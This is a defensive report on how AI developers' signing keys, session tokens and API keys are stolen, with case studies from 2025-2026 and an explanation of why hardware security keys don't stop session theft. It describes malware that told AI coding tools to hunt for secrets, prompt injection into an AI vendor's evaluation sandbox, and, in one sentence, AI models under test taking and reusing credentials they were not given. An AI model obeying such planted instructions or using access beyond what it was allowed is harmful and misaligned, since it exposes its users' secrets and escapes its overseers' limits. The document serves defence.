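# Protecting code-signing keys and session tokens at AI developers

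## Signing keys, session tokens and what an AI developer uses them for

A company that builds AI models ships ordinary software, such as desktop apps, command-line tools and packages that other programmers install, as well as files of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It uses signing keys to create digital signatures, which let users and their machines tell the company's files from a stranger's. Session tokens keep its staff and automated build jobs logged in to code hosts, cloud accounts and package registries throughout the day. Signing keys and session tokens are both data, so anyone who copies one can usually do whatever its owner could do with it.

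### Making and checking a signature

The signer first generates a key pair, made up of a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same digest, or to build a file that gives a digest chosen in advance. The software then computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and the signer sends the file with its signature. The recipient's machine hashes the received file and uses the public key to check the signature against that digest. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails.

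The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves three algorithms for digital signatures in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). In one of them, RSA, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is (n, d). The signature on a digest m is s = m^d mod n, the remainder after dividing m^d by n, and the verifier checks that s^e mod n equals m. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a digest of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the verifier finds that 16^3 mod 33 = 4. Real systems pad the digest first and use an n of at least 2,048 bits. At that size, nobody knows a practical way to work out d from the public key on today's computers.

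A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the private key. The signer could still be a thief with a copy of the key, because no test of the signature itself can distinguish a thief's signatures from the owner's.

### Certificates and notarisation

The verifier must also confirm who owns the public key. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A trusted party, called a certification authority, therefore checks the owner's identity and signs a certificate containing the owner's name and public key. A code-signing certificate links a software developer to a public key in this way.

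For Mac apps that people download from outside Apple's App Store, Apple is the certificate authority and issues a Developer ID certificate. According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, the account holder can create up to five for apps and five for installers. OpenAI lists the values that a business can use to recognise its Mac apps: a Team ID (2DC432GLL2), an organisation name ("OpenAI OpCo, LLC") and the fingerprint, or hash, of the current certificate. When OpenAI replaced its certificate in 2026, the fingerprint changed but the Team ID did not, so a business that checks only the Team ID cannot tell the old certificate from the new one.

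Companies and reporters often use "stolen certificate" to describe the theft of a private key, which developers often store in the same file as the certificate. The damage comes from the stolen key, since the certificate is public and included in every copy of the signed app.

A signing certificate can expire or be revoked, with different effects. An app whose certificate has expired still installs and runs if the certificate was valid when the developer built the app, but an installer package needs a new signature. Apple warns that once it revokes a certificate, apps signed with it can no longer be installed, and copies already on people's machines no longer launch. Revoking a stolen key's certificate therefore disables the developer's genuine apps along with any fakes.

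Notarisation is a separate check. The developer, or anyone else in the distribution chain, uploads the signed app to Apple. An automated service scans it for malicious content and signing faults, usually in under an hour, and returns a ticket. When a user first opens the app, Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded software, looks for that ticket attached to the app or online. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the signature proves that nobody has altered the app since the developer signed it, while the ticket proves that Apple received a copy and found no known malware in it.

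Notarization makes a stolen signing key harder to misuse. Under default settings, a Mac blocks a signed app that lacks a ticket, so the thief has to submit the malware to Apple and hope the scan misses it. Apple also records the software distributed under each key. An owner who finds unauthorised versions can work with Apple to revoke their tickets, as Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* explains. The protection is limited because the scan looks for known malware, a determined user can bypass the warning, and Windows has no matching step for ordinary desktop programs.

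### What happens after login

A web server can't connect a request to an earlier login unless the request includes something that identifies that login. So once a user has entered a password and passed any second check, the server generates a long random string, called a session token, and sends it to the browser. The browser stores the token, usually as a cookie, and attaches it to every later request. The server uses the token to find the user's account, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again until the session ends.

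*Session Management*, a chapter of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), requires session secrets to be at least 64 bits long and to come from an approved random generator. This makes guessing impractical, so an attacker will try to copy the token instead.

Most session tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds a copy can use in the same way as any other holder (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). Any credential that works this way is a bearer credential. With proof of possession, the sender must also show that it holds a private key tied to the token, so a copied token alone fails. Browser cookies do not normally require this proof. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard meant to change this, observes that common operating systems generally give browsers no place to store session data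 that other software with the same privileges cannot read.

How quickly an owner can cancel a token depends on how the server checks it. In a stateful system, the server keeps a central record of every session, and an administrator can end a session by deleting its record. In a stateless system, the token carries all the necessary information and is signed by the service that issued it, so the receiving application can check the signature without consulting a central record. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft, note that stateless systems handle heavy traffic better but are somewhat less secure, because their tokens are harder to revoke. Such a token may keep working until it expires.

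Stateless tokens also depend on their own signing key. An attacker who steals that key gains more than one who steals a single token, because the key can be used to make new tokens for any account on a system that trusts it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an attack in which foreign actors used a cloud vendor's stolen key to forge tokens and read US government email, taking more than 60,000 messages from a single agency. The key should have worked only in the vendor's commercial environment, but the vendor's validation checks failed.

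### How long tokens last, and who holds them

The credentials that keep people and programs logged in differ a good deal in lifetime:

- Browser cookies belong to a person and sit in the browser's files on that person's laptop. Each site sets the lifetime, from minutes to weeks. NIST advises against bearer cookies that survive a restart of the browser, but plenty of sites use them anyway.
- Refresh tokens belong to an app that acts for a person, such as a command-line tool. The app makes its requests with a short-lived access token (one hour, in the example that Jones and Hardt give) and trades the refresh token for a new one when the hour is up. Both can outlive the session in which the person logged in, so logging out of a website may leave them working.
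- API keys are fixed strings that identify a customer or a program to a service. They sit in configuration files, environment variables and secret stores. Many services set no expiry date, and the key then works until somebody deletes it.
- Package-publishing tokens let a person or a build job upload new versions of a package to a public registry. They last for days or months.
- SSH keys are private-key files that engineers and servers use to log in to other machines and to upload code. The file never crosses the network, because the holder's machine proves possession by signing a challenge. A copied file still works as well as the original unless a passphrase protects it, and ordinary SSH keys have no expiry date.
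- Workload identities belong to an automated job and to no person. The job presents proof of what it is, typically a signed statement from the build platform naming the repository and workflow, and receives a credential that lasts for minutes or hours. A thief finds no stored secret between runs, though malware inside a running job can still use what the job has.

The rules for publishing tokens have changed quickly, at least on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which GitHub runs. Until October 2025, the owner of an npm token with write access could set it never to expire. GitHub then limited new ones to 90 days and cut the default from 30 days to seven (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). In December it cancelled all tokens of the older "classic" type and shortened an ordinary command-line login to two hours (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management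 now available*, 2025).

Nobody is present during an automated build to pass a second authentication check, so npm lets owners create tokens that skip it. A thief with one of these tokens could once add a maintainer, create more tokens and take over the whole account. GitHub ended that in July 2026 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026), but a thief can still use such a token to publish a new version directly, and GitHub does not plan to block this until January 2027. The replacement is a "stage-only" token, which uploads a version that a maintainer must then approve with a second factor. npm's *About access tokens* cautions that even a stage-only token is not a general security boundary. Anyone holding it can still change the labels that decide which version people install by default, so a thief could presumably point them to an old release with a known flaw.

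### What an AI developer holds

In the table, a container is a package of software together with everything it needs to run. A commit is a recorded change to source code. A model hub is a website where developers publish weights for others to download. The classifiers in the last row are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and evaluation tools are programs that test a model before release. The table lists the more usual places to keep signing keys, but some developers keep theirs in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and does not release the key.

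| Credential | Where it usually sits | What a thief could do with it | How the owner cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-signing keys | The secret store of the build service; sometimes a source repository or an engineer's laptop | Sign malware so that it appears to come from the developer | Ask the platform owner or certificate authority to revoke the certificate; on macOS, have Apple block new notarisations first |
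| Package-publishing rights | A registry account, plus tokens in build jobs and laptop configuration files | Publish an infected version that other people's machines install automatically | Delete the tokens, remove unknown maintainers and withdraw the bad version |
| Container and model-file signing keys | A build job, a cloud key service or a plain file | Sign a replaced container or altered weights so that a customer's check passes | Publish a new public key and get every customer to stop trusting the old one; revoke the certificate if there is one |
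| Commit-signing keys | An engineer's laptop | Make a code change look like that engineer's work (uploading it takes separate access) | Remove the public key from the engineer's account on the code host |
| Model-hub accounts | A browser session, plus tokens on laptops and in upload jobs | Replace published weights or download private ones | End the sessions, delete the tokens and compare the published files with known hashes |
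| Cloud sessions | Browser cookies and the files of command-line tools | Read stored weights and data, start machines, create further credentials | End the sessions at both the login service and the cloud provider, then look for new credentials that the thief made |
| Rights to release classifiers and evaluation tools | Permissions on a source repository and on the deployment system | Ship a classifier that lets dangerous requests through, or a test that reports a false pass | Remove the permission, restore the last trusted version and rerun the affected tests |

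The rows differ most in the last column. A developer can delete a token or end a cloud session by itself, often in minutes, but cancelling a signing key requires Apple to act, thousands of users to update, or every customer who checks signatures to change a setting. For model files, no platform owner has Apple's power to block a bad signature on everyone's machine at once.

### Two kinds of harm

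Theft of these credentials can harm the developer's users or the developer itself, and the two kinds of harm call for different repairs. In the first case, the thief impersonates the developer with a fake app or altered weights, and need not touch the developer's servers again. OpenAI came close to this on 31 March 2026. Hackers had hijacked the account of a maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two infected updates, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the unrelated news site Axios. An infected version then ran inside the automated job that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the signing certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. If it had, the hackers could have signed their own code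 as OpenAI's.

In the second case the thief uses the credential to get into the developer's own systems. Six weeks after the Axios incident, OpenAI disclosed that malware from another infected library had reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers accessed some of the internal source repositories those employees could open and copied a limited set of credentials from them. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the credentials or reached customer data, though this rests on the company's own account. The affected repositories also contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products, so the breach put OpenAI's users at risk as well.

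## How credentials are stolen from developer machines and build systems

Both of OpenAI's 2026 incidents began when a machine at the company installed an infected library during ordinary work. Most thefts of developer credentials work similarly. The thief gets code to run on a laptop or in a build job, and the code collects the credentials it can read and sends them out. The thief then uses or sells them. Often one of the credentials gives access to another company's systems, where the process starts again.

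### Why developers' machines are worth attacking

A developer's laptop usually holds far more credentials than an accountant's. Besides browser sessions, it is likely to hold tokens for the code host and the package registry, a cloud login, SSH keys, and API keys for two or three AI services. Many of these grant broad rights, because a developer who has to fix a broken build quickly needs permission to change it. Build jobs tend to hold fewer credentials, but these can include credentials for publishing or signing software.

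Web servers seem to be a poorer source of credentials for publishing software. CloudSEK, a security firm, recovered the log of a campaign that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers between 9 and 19 November 2026. Of these, 2,989 were for AI services and only 166 were for GitHub, GitLab or npm, according to TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one campaign against one kind of web application.

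Developers also routinely install code written by strangers. A project that names a dozen libraries may pull in hundreds, because those libraries have their own dependencies, and npm has long let a package run a script during installation. Code editor extensions carry the same risk. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after adding a fake extension for the Solidity programming language to Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension installed an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys. The fake ranked fourth in the extension store's search results and the genuine extension eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently.

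The security firm LayerX found that any extension running in Cursor could read the API keys and session tokens that the editor stored. No permission prompt appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys*.

Coding agents have given thieves more credentials to steal. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, runs commands and edits code on a developer's behalf. It needs a login to the model provider, and people often connect it to the code host and the cloud as well. The security company Symantec reported on 15 October 2026 that new versions of Aoki, an infostealer first seen earlier that year, steal these tools' session files and keys. Earlier versions targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers but not AI files, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The newest version looks for credentials for Claude,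 ChatGPT, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and several others. A thief with these credentials can send requests as the developer and at the developer's expense, and may be able to reach the repositories and cloud accounts connected to the tool.

AI models under test have also taken credentials that nobody meant them to have and reused them on other systems.

### Nx, August 2025: a theft from start to finish

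Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, had 5.5 million downloads a week in August 2025. Its repository ran an automated job on changes proposed by outsiders, and the job had more permissions than they did. Unknown attackers used that job to steal credentials, and on 26 August they published infected versions of Nx on npm. The versions stayed up for 5 hours and 20 minutes.

An installation script in the package searched each machine for tokens, keys and other secrets. It also looked for AI coding tools and instructed any it found to do the searching. About three-quarters of these attempts to use AI tools failed because the tool was missing, the model refused or something was misconfigured, according to Greenbot's *AI turned against developers* (2025), which relays an investigation by the cloud-security firm Wiz.

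The malware then uploaded what it had stolen to public repositories on GitHub. The attackers presumably chose GitHub because developers' machines connect to it routinely, so the uploads would look like normal traffic. GitHub took the repositories down after eight hours, but the attackers had already copied the contents. The first wave hit 1,700 users and leaked over 2,000 working secrets and 20,000 files.

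Taking down the packages and repositories did not revoke the tokens already copied. On 28 and 29 August, thieves used stolen GitHub logins to make private repositories public, exposing 480 more accounts and 6,700 private projects. From 31 August they did the same to a single organisation and leaked 500 more repositories. Days after the attack, nearly 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked, as did 5% of the GitHub tokens.

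The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes how one group used a single token from the Nx attack. Google, which later traced the group's steps, calls it UNC6426, using the prefix "UNC" for activity it has not tied to a known group. An employee of the victim company opened a code editor with an Nx extension, which triggered an update and ran the malware. Two days later, the group used the employee's GitHub token to search the company's build system and found the credentials of a service account, which is an account for automated jobs. The company had set up its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to trust jobs from its GitHub account, so the group could request a short-lived cloud credential in a job's name. The role attached to that credential had permission to create other roles, and the group used it to create one with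 full administrator rights.

All this took less than 72 hours. The group then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

The cloud credential in this case was a workload identity, so the malware had no permanent cloud key to find on the laptop. The group still got in because it controlled an account that the cloud provider trusted, and because the role behind that account could do far more than the job needed.

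### Other ways in

In the Axios attack of March 2026, the attackers got into the maintainer's account by deceiving the maintainer. Their infected versions were available for about three hours. Few people would come across a new release in that time, but automated jobs may fetch the newest version every time they run.

In another 2026 case, an infostealer infection at Context.ai, an AI start-up, led thieves to an OAuth token, the credential an app receives when a user clicks "allow" and lets it act on an account elsewhere. The thieves used the token to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company, which suffered the most harm. Vercel could still have been exposed even if all its own laptops had been free of malware, because another company held the token.

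Some malware steals tokens from build jobs while they run. TanStack also lost its publishing token inside a build job. Google describes a group, UNC6780, whose malware reads tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines. The stolen tokens can be used to publish infected packages that pass automated trust checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The same malware plants files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them.

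*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how a Russian-speaking group it calls GTG-50020 stole credentials from an AI vendor's test system rather than from a laptop. The group had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms. It had taken roughly 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or by selling the data. It then turned to AI companies and injected malicious instructions into one vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. This exposed the credentials in the sandbox, including the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers. The group switched its own AI tools to those keys and continued its attacks at the vendor's expense.

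The group then used the same infrastructure to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It reused the method that had worked once, with slight changes for each target. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes. Anthropic says that all of them failed and that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems, but it does not say how many of the companies the group breached. The case matters to AI developers because the group looked for a way to the model through vendors that held AI credentials.

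### Reuse and resale

A thief first has to find out which stolen credentials work. Wiz traced the leaks of two companies' AI keys in late 2026 to platforms that host other people's AI applications. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft by sending one request from a home internet address that was being used to test several organisations' keys at once.

After that, the first company's key received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz takes to be a check that it still worked. On the fourth day the volume jumped to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The other company's key turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, where one address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. An owner who watched only for a jump in the bill would have missed the theft for days. The two bursts together cost more than $100,000 at list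 prices, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Anthropic describes a market in which thieves sell keys and session tokens to brokers, who supply resellers of cheap AI access. The resellers use each key until its allowance runs out, then switch to the next. Google found more buyers and sellers in 2026, and the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during the year, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

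METR, an organisation that tests AI models, left an agent's control page exposed to the internet. An attacker found the page, asked the agent for its API key, and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits used at about $600,000.

Some resellers of AI model access steal their own customers' logins. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it called discounted Claude access but connected customers to a different model. The software those customers installed stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. In a similar scheme, the malware stayed on the victim's machine and watched for new sessions, so if the victim reset a stolen login, the thieves got the new one too.

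Attackers also use stolen keys to run further attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, used one victim's AI key to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Anthropic says it saw a lone French-speaking activist run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

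The time between theft and serious damage can range from minutes to weeks. Microsoft has seen attackers use ARTEX, an AI-driven tool built for authorised security testing, to search GitHub for secrets that developers had left in public code. In one case, an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate needed about three hours to get from one developer's token to full control of the victim's cloud. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes GitHub tokens stolen in May 2026 that intruders reused weeks later, so two weeks without signs of misuse is weak evidence that nobody has copied a credential.

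### How a theft spreads: Fireworks AI and Cursor

The longest documented attack chain among these cases ran from a cloud provider through Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other businesses, to Cursor's users in the autumn of 2026. Cursor published its account on 13 November, and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) follows it closely. The dates of the earliest events come from Fireworks' statement, as reported by the Russian business magazine Инк.

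1. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security failure. Attackers used it the next day to enter Fireworks' development systems.
2. They obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a read-only store through which Cursor shared data, including records of coding-agent sessions. Most of the records dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.
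3. Some of the records contained credentials in plain text. With these the attackers got into business software that Cursor used, where they found archived source code, support messages and more credentials, some of which users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October they used a stolen internal credential to put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into Cursor's extension marketplace.
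5. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November.

Read-only access to old records was enough for this attack. The exposed API credentials affected less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but the attackers needed only a few that worked. Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion before the altered extension appeared. The company revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed, but the attackers already had one that could publish extensions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*.

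The attacker put the copies "directly on the cache" that serves Cursor's marketplace, according to a Cursor notice quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Early reports had said the copies were on Open VSX, the public store from which Cursor draws extensions. Cursor later said that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension was compromised. If so, users could not have avoided the malware by checking that Anthropic was a trustworthy publisher.

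The altered extension tried to give the attacker a lasting remote login to each developer's machine. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could have used these names to choose which machines to return to, as researchers at the security firm Phorion explained in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The remote login failed on many Macs and Windows machines, partly because the extension lacked administrator rights and partly because of a programming error. If it had worked on those machines, step 5 could have led to several thousand more thefts.

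A break-in at a software supplier can do more damage because the supplier holds access to many customers. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a supplier of online business software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied over 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

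### What the thieves want, and how anyone knows

Most of the thieves in these cases appear to want money, though the evidence ranges from a ransom demand to an educated guess.

| Group or malware | Apparent aim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6780 | Selling AI-tool credentials | Google has observed it selling them to other criminal groups |
| Fireworks AI intruders | Probably selling access to models | Fireworks' own belief |
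| Users of Aoki | Money | Symantec infers it from the cryptocurrency wallets on the malware's target list, and knows of no group behind it |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Extortion | Payment demands and stolen data posted on a public website; the link to ShinyHunters is Anthropic's suspicion |
| GTG-50020 | Extortion or sale of data, then an unreleased model | The sums it sought, and a stated goal that Anthropic reports |
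| GTG-20006 | Espionage for Russia | Ukrainian and European government targets, a Russian-speaking operator, and a match with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
| UNC6508 | Espionage for China | Google's attribution, and targets in AI research |

A ransom demand or an offer of sale is good evidence of what a group wants, even when nobody knows who its members are. A list of targets is weaker evidence. Aoki's list shows what the malware can take, but a spy could use the same malware for another purpose. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* reports that Fireworks believes its attackers hoped to resell model access. That fits the state of the market, but the company has not named a culprit.

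Anthropic could observe GTG-50020 unusually well because the group used Claude in its attacks, so Anthropic's account of the group's goal is fairly strong evidence. Its statement that every attempt failed is harder to assess, because the group was after Anthropic's own model.

Another suggested motive is distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. OpenCode and CommandCode, which make tools for programmers, blamed it for their autumn 2026 breaches. After the OpenCode breach, users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Distillation and ordinary resale both take a very large number of model calls, so heavy use of a stolen key could point to either. Wiz notes that others have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation,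 but it does not link those laboratories to these thefts.

By early November 2026, Wiz had counted at least 14 AI hosting and development platforms that had reported incidents since October. It found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group, so the autumn breaches may not have been one campaign. Three of the platforms, including Fireworks, saw signs of a swarm of AI agents, but different attackers could leave the same signs by using public attack tools. ARTEX, one of these tools, had more than 12,000 copies on GitHub by the time its author closed the source code.

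Resale weakens the connection further, because the thief and the eventual user may be strangers. Wiz believes that the people who reused the tokens stolen in May did not steal them. TeamPCP, the group behind a run of software compromises in the first half of 2026, listed about 4,000 stolen private repositories for sale. If a petty criminal steals a developer's token, a different kind of attacker may therefore end up using it.

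There is less public evidence of espionage against AI developers than of crime against them. Google says state-sponsored groups increasingly target proprietary AI research and models, at AI laboratories and elsewhere. Its example, UNC6508, targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Most of the targets Anthropic lists for GTG-20006 are governments, embassies and defence firms. Storm-0940, which Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, has attacked IT and software vendors to reach their customers' data, much as the criminals do. None of these cases shows a state stealing model weights from a leading AI developer. That is only modest reassurance, because spies have strong reasons to keep a theft secret, unlike extortionists, who must reveal it to get paid.

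## Why a hardware security key does not stop session theft

Most of the thieves described so far did not have to get past a login page, because they copied session tokens, API keys or publishing tokens that work without a fresh login. A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a laptop or holds against a phone to prove who is logging in. It protects the login very well but does little to protect the tokens that the service issues afterwards.

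### A login, step by step

Most hardware security keys follow FIDO2, a pair of standards. WebAuthn covers the exchange between the website and the browser, and CTAP covers the exchange between the browser and the key. The current version of WebAuthn is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which became a full web standard on 25 August.

An employee first registers the key with a site. The key generates a key pair for that site alone and sends back the public half, which the server stores. A later login runs as follows:

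1. The server sends a challenge, a random value that it will accept only once. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, so that nobody can guess it.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page that asked for the login. The browser fills in the address itself, so a fake page cannot supply a false one.
3. The browser sends the key a hash of this record and the site's domain name. The key looks up the private key for that name and waits for the employee to touch it. Some keys also ask for a PIN or a fingerprint.
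4. After the touch, the key signs and returns the signature. The key's part in the login ends here.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.
6. The server issues a session token, usually as a cookie.

In step 4, the key signs the message A ‖ H(C), where A is the key's own data (including a hash of the site's name and a flag for whether the user touched the key), C is the browser's record, H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ joins the two parts end to end. Changing the challenge or the address in C changes H(C), so the signature check fails.

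Step 5 establishes who is logging in. After step 6, the server normally checks only that a request carries a valid token, so the security key does not need to be present. NIST makes the same distinction when it states that cookies "are not authenticators", though they are suitable as short-term secrets during a session.

### What the key does stop

People reuse passwords, and thieves try passwords leaked from one site on many others. A leaked password alone won't get a thief into a site that also requires a hardware key. Breaking into the site's login database doesn't help the thief much either, because it holds only public keys.

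The key, unlike one-time codes, also defeats fake login pages. If an employee types a password and a six-digit code into a copy of the company's login page, the thief's software enters both on the real page within seconds, and the real site issues the thief a session token. NIST does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session the employee meant it for.

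With a hardware key, the same trick fails at step 3. The browser passes on the fake site's name, and the device holds no private key for that name. If a faulty device signed anyway, the real server would reject the login because the record would contain the wrong address. The employee doesn't have to notice the fake site, which is why NIST treats phishing resistance as a property of the protocol, not the user.

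The best-known practical test came in 2022, when phishing attacks hit both Twilio, a communications company, and Cloudflare, a network company. According to the FIDO Alliance, only Cloudflare, which had issued FIDO keys to all its staff, prevented a full attack. The comparison covers only two companies, and the FIDO Alliance exists to promote these keys, but the result is what one would expect from the keys' design.

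*MFA statistics*, a post by the software vendor Swif, cites an estimate from Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* that phishing-resistant login can block more than 99% of identity-based attacks. According to the same post, 97% of identity attacks are password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. A defence that stopped only password spraying would therefore block about 97% of these attacks, so the 99% estimate is almost no evidence of protection against stolen tokens.

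### A token copied after login

Malware on the employee's laptop can copy the cookie from step 6 and send it to a thief, who loads it into a browser on another computer. If the cookie is a bearer token, the server accepts it without issuing a challenge, so the thief doesn't need the key.

A strong login can even make a stolen token more useful to a thief. Under NIST's guidelines, a session should inherit the assurance level of the login that started it. A service that reserves its most sensitive pages for people who logged in with a hardware key may therefore show those pages to a thief who has one of their tokens.

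### Malware that acts inside the live session

Malware on an employee's laptop can use a session token without sending it anywhere, by making requests through the employee's own browser while they work. Those requests come from the usual machine and network address. Device-bound sessions, which tie a token to one machine, would not prevent this either. According to W3C's draft of that standard, any program running as the user will probably still be able to use the machine's session key.

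Getting the hardware key to sign a new login is harder because someone has to touch it. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) describes malware that inserts itself between the browser and the key. The attack works only if the malware is already on the machine and the user is there to respond.

The touch requirement protects well against malware running overnight, but less well during working hours. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) considers an attacker who wants the user to approve one login that the attacker has chosen. The attacker can inject a script into a web page, replace the browser functions that handle the login, and redirect the request. Most hardware keys have no display, so the employee relies on the laptop to show what the touch will approve, and malware may control what the laptop shows. An employee who logs in several times a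 day probably won't question one more prompt.

Each touch of a hardware key should give an attacker only one signature. Software substitutes can be less strict. *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators* (2026) proposes one that the user unlocks with a PIN and a smart card or similar token. Malware that arrives while the authenticator is unlocked could trigger further logins until the user locks the authenticator again, but it could not copy the private keys.

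### Weaker logins and approvals

People lose hardware keys, so many services also let them log in another way, such as with a code sent by text message or a link sent to a recovery address. An attacker will choose the easiest route. If the service accepts a text-message code from an employee who owns a hardware key, the attacker can use a fake login page to collect the code and log in without the key.

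Weaker login methods remain common. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* found that 93.0% of users still used passwords and 15.3% still used text-message codes. Okta sells login services, and its figures don't show how many of those users also had a hardware key. A service that offers a phishing-resistant login can meet the middle of the three levels in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* while still accepting logins that aren't phishing-resistant. Only the strictest level rules out such logins, although US federal agencies must require phishing-resistant login from their own staff at the middle level too.

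The usual reason for keeping a fallback such as text-message login codes is that a lost key would lock its owner out. W3C advises sites to let users register several keys on one account, so an AI developer can give each engineer two, with the spare kept in a safe place, and turn off text-message codes for anyone who can publish software or reach production systems.

An employee can also use the hardware key on the genuine site and still let a thief in. Many services let a person approve another device by typing a short code, which is useful for a command-line tool on a machine with no browser. A thief can start such a login and send the employee the code with a plausible story. If the employee enters it on the real site and touches the key, the address check passes because the site is genuine, and the service issues a token to the thief's machine. An employee can give a thief access in much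 the same way by approving a malicious app. Even a legitimate app's token can be stolen later, as happened to Context.ai in the theft that led to the Vercel breach.

Attackers may also try to register their own key, which would let them return after the stolen session ends. According to W3C, an attacker who swaps in a different key during registration risks discovery, because the owner's real key then fails at any login the attacker does not tamper with. Adding a second key to an account that already has one would be harder to notice, since the owner's key keeps working. To guard against this, a service can require a touch of the existing key before it accepts another, and notify the owner.

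### Credentials that never pass through the second factor

API keys, SSH keys and publishing tokens don't go through a login page. A service that receives an API key looks it up and answers the request. An ordinary SSH key is a file on the laptop, so the SSH client can sign with it without anyone touching a hardware key. The service may have required a hardware key when the employee created the credential, but it doesn't require one each time someone uses it.

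UNC6426, the group in the Nx case, already had an employee's GitHub token, so a hardware key on that employee's account would not have kept the group out of the build system. NIST does not allow services to treat an access token alone as evidence that the user is present.

Automated jobs also rely on credentials that work without anyone touching a hardware key, so a company that gives keys to all its staff may still have hundreds of these credentials that can publish a package or read a private repository.

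### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an engineer logs in with a hardware key at 09:00, and the session lasts 12 hours, the longest that NIST allows at its strictest level. Malware copies the session token at 09:40. The thief can then use the token until the session ends at 21:00, which is 11 hours and 20 minutes of access without a prompt for the key.

NIST also recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity, but this may not stop a thief, whose requests count as activity. A script that loads one page every ten minutes would keep the session open while the engineer is away.

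Requiring the user to log in again could shorten the time a thief can use a stolen token, depending on how the site implements the requirement. The table assumes that the malware copied the token once and then stopped.

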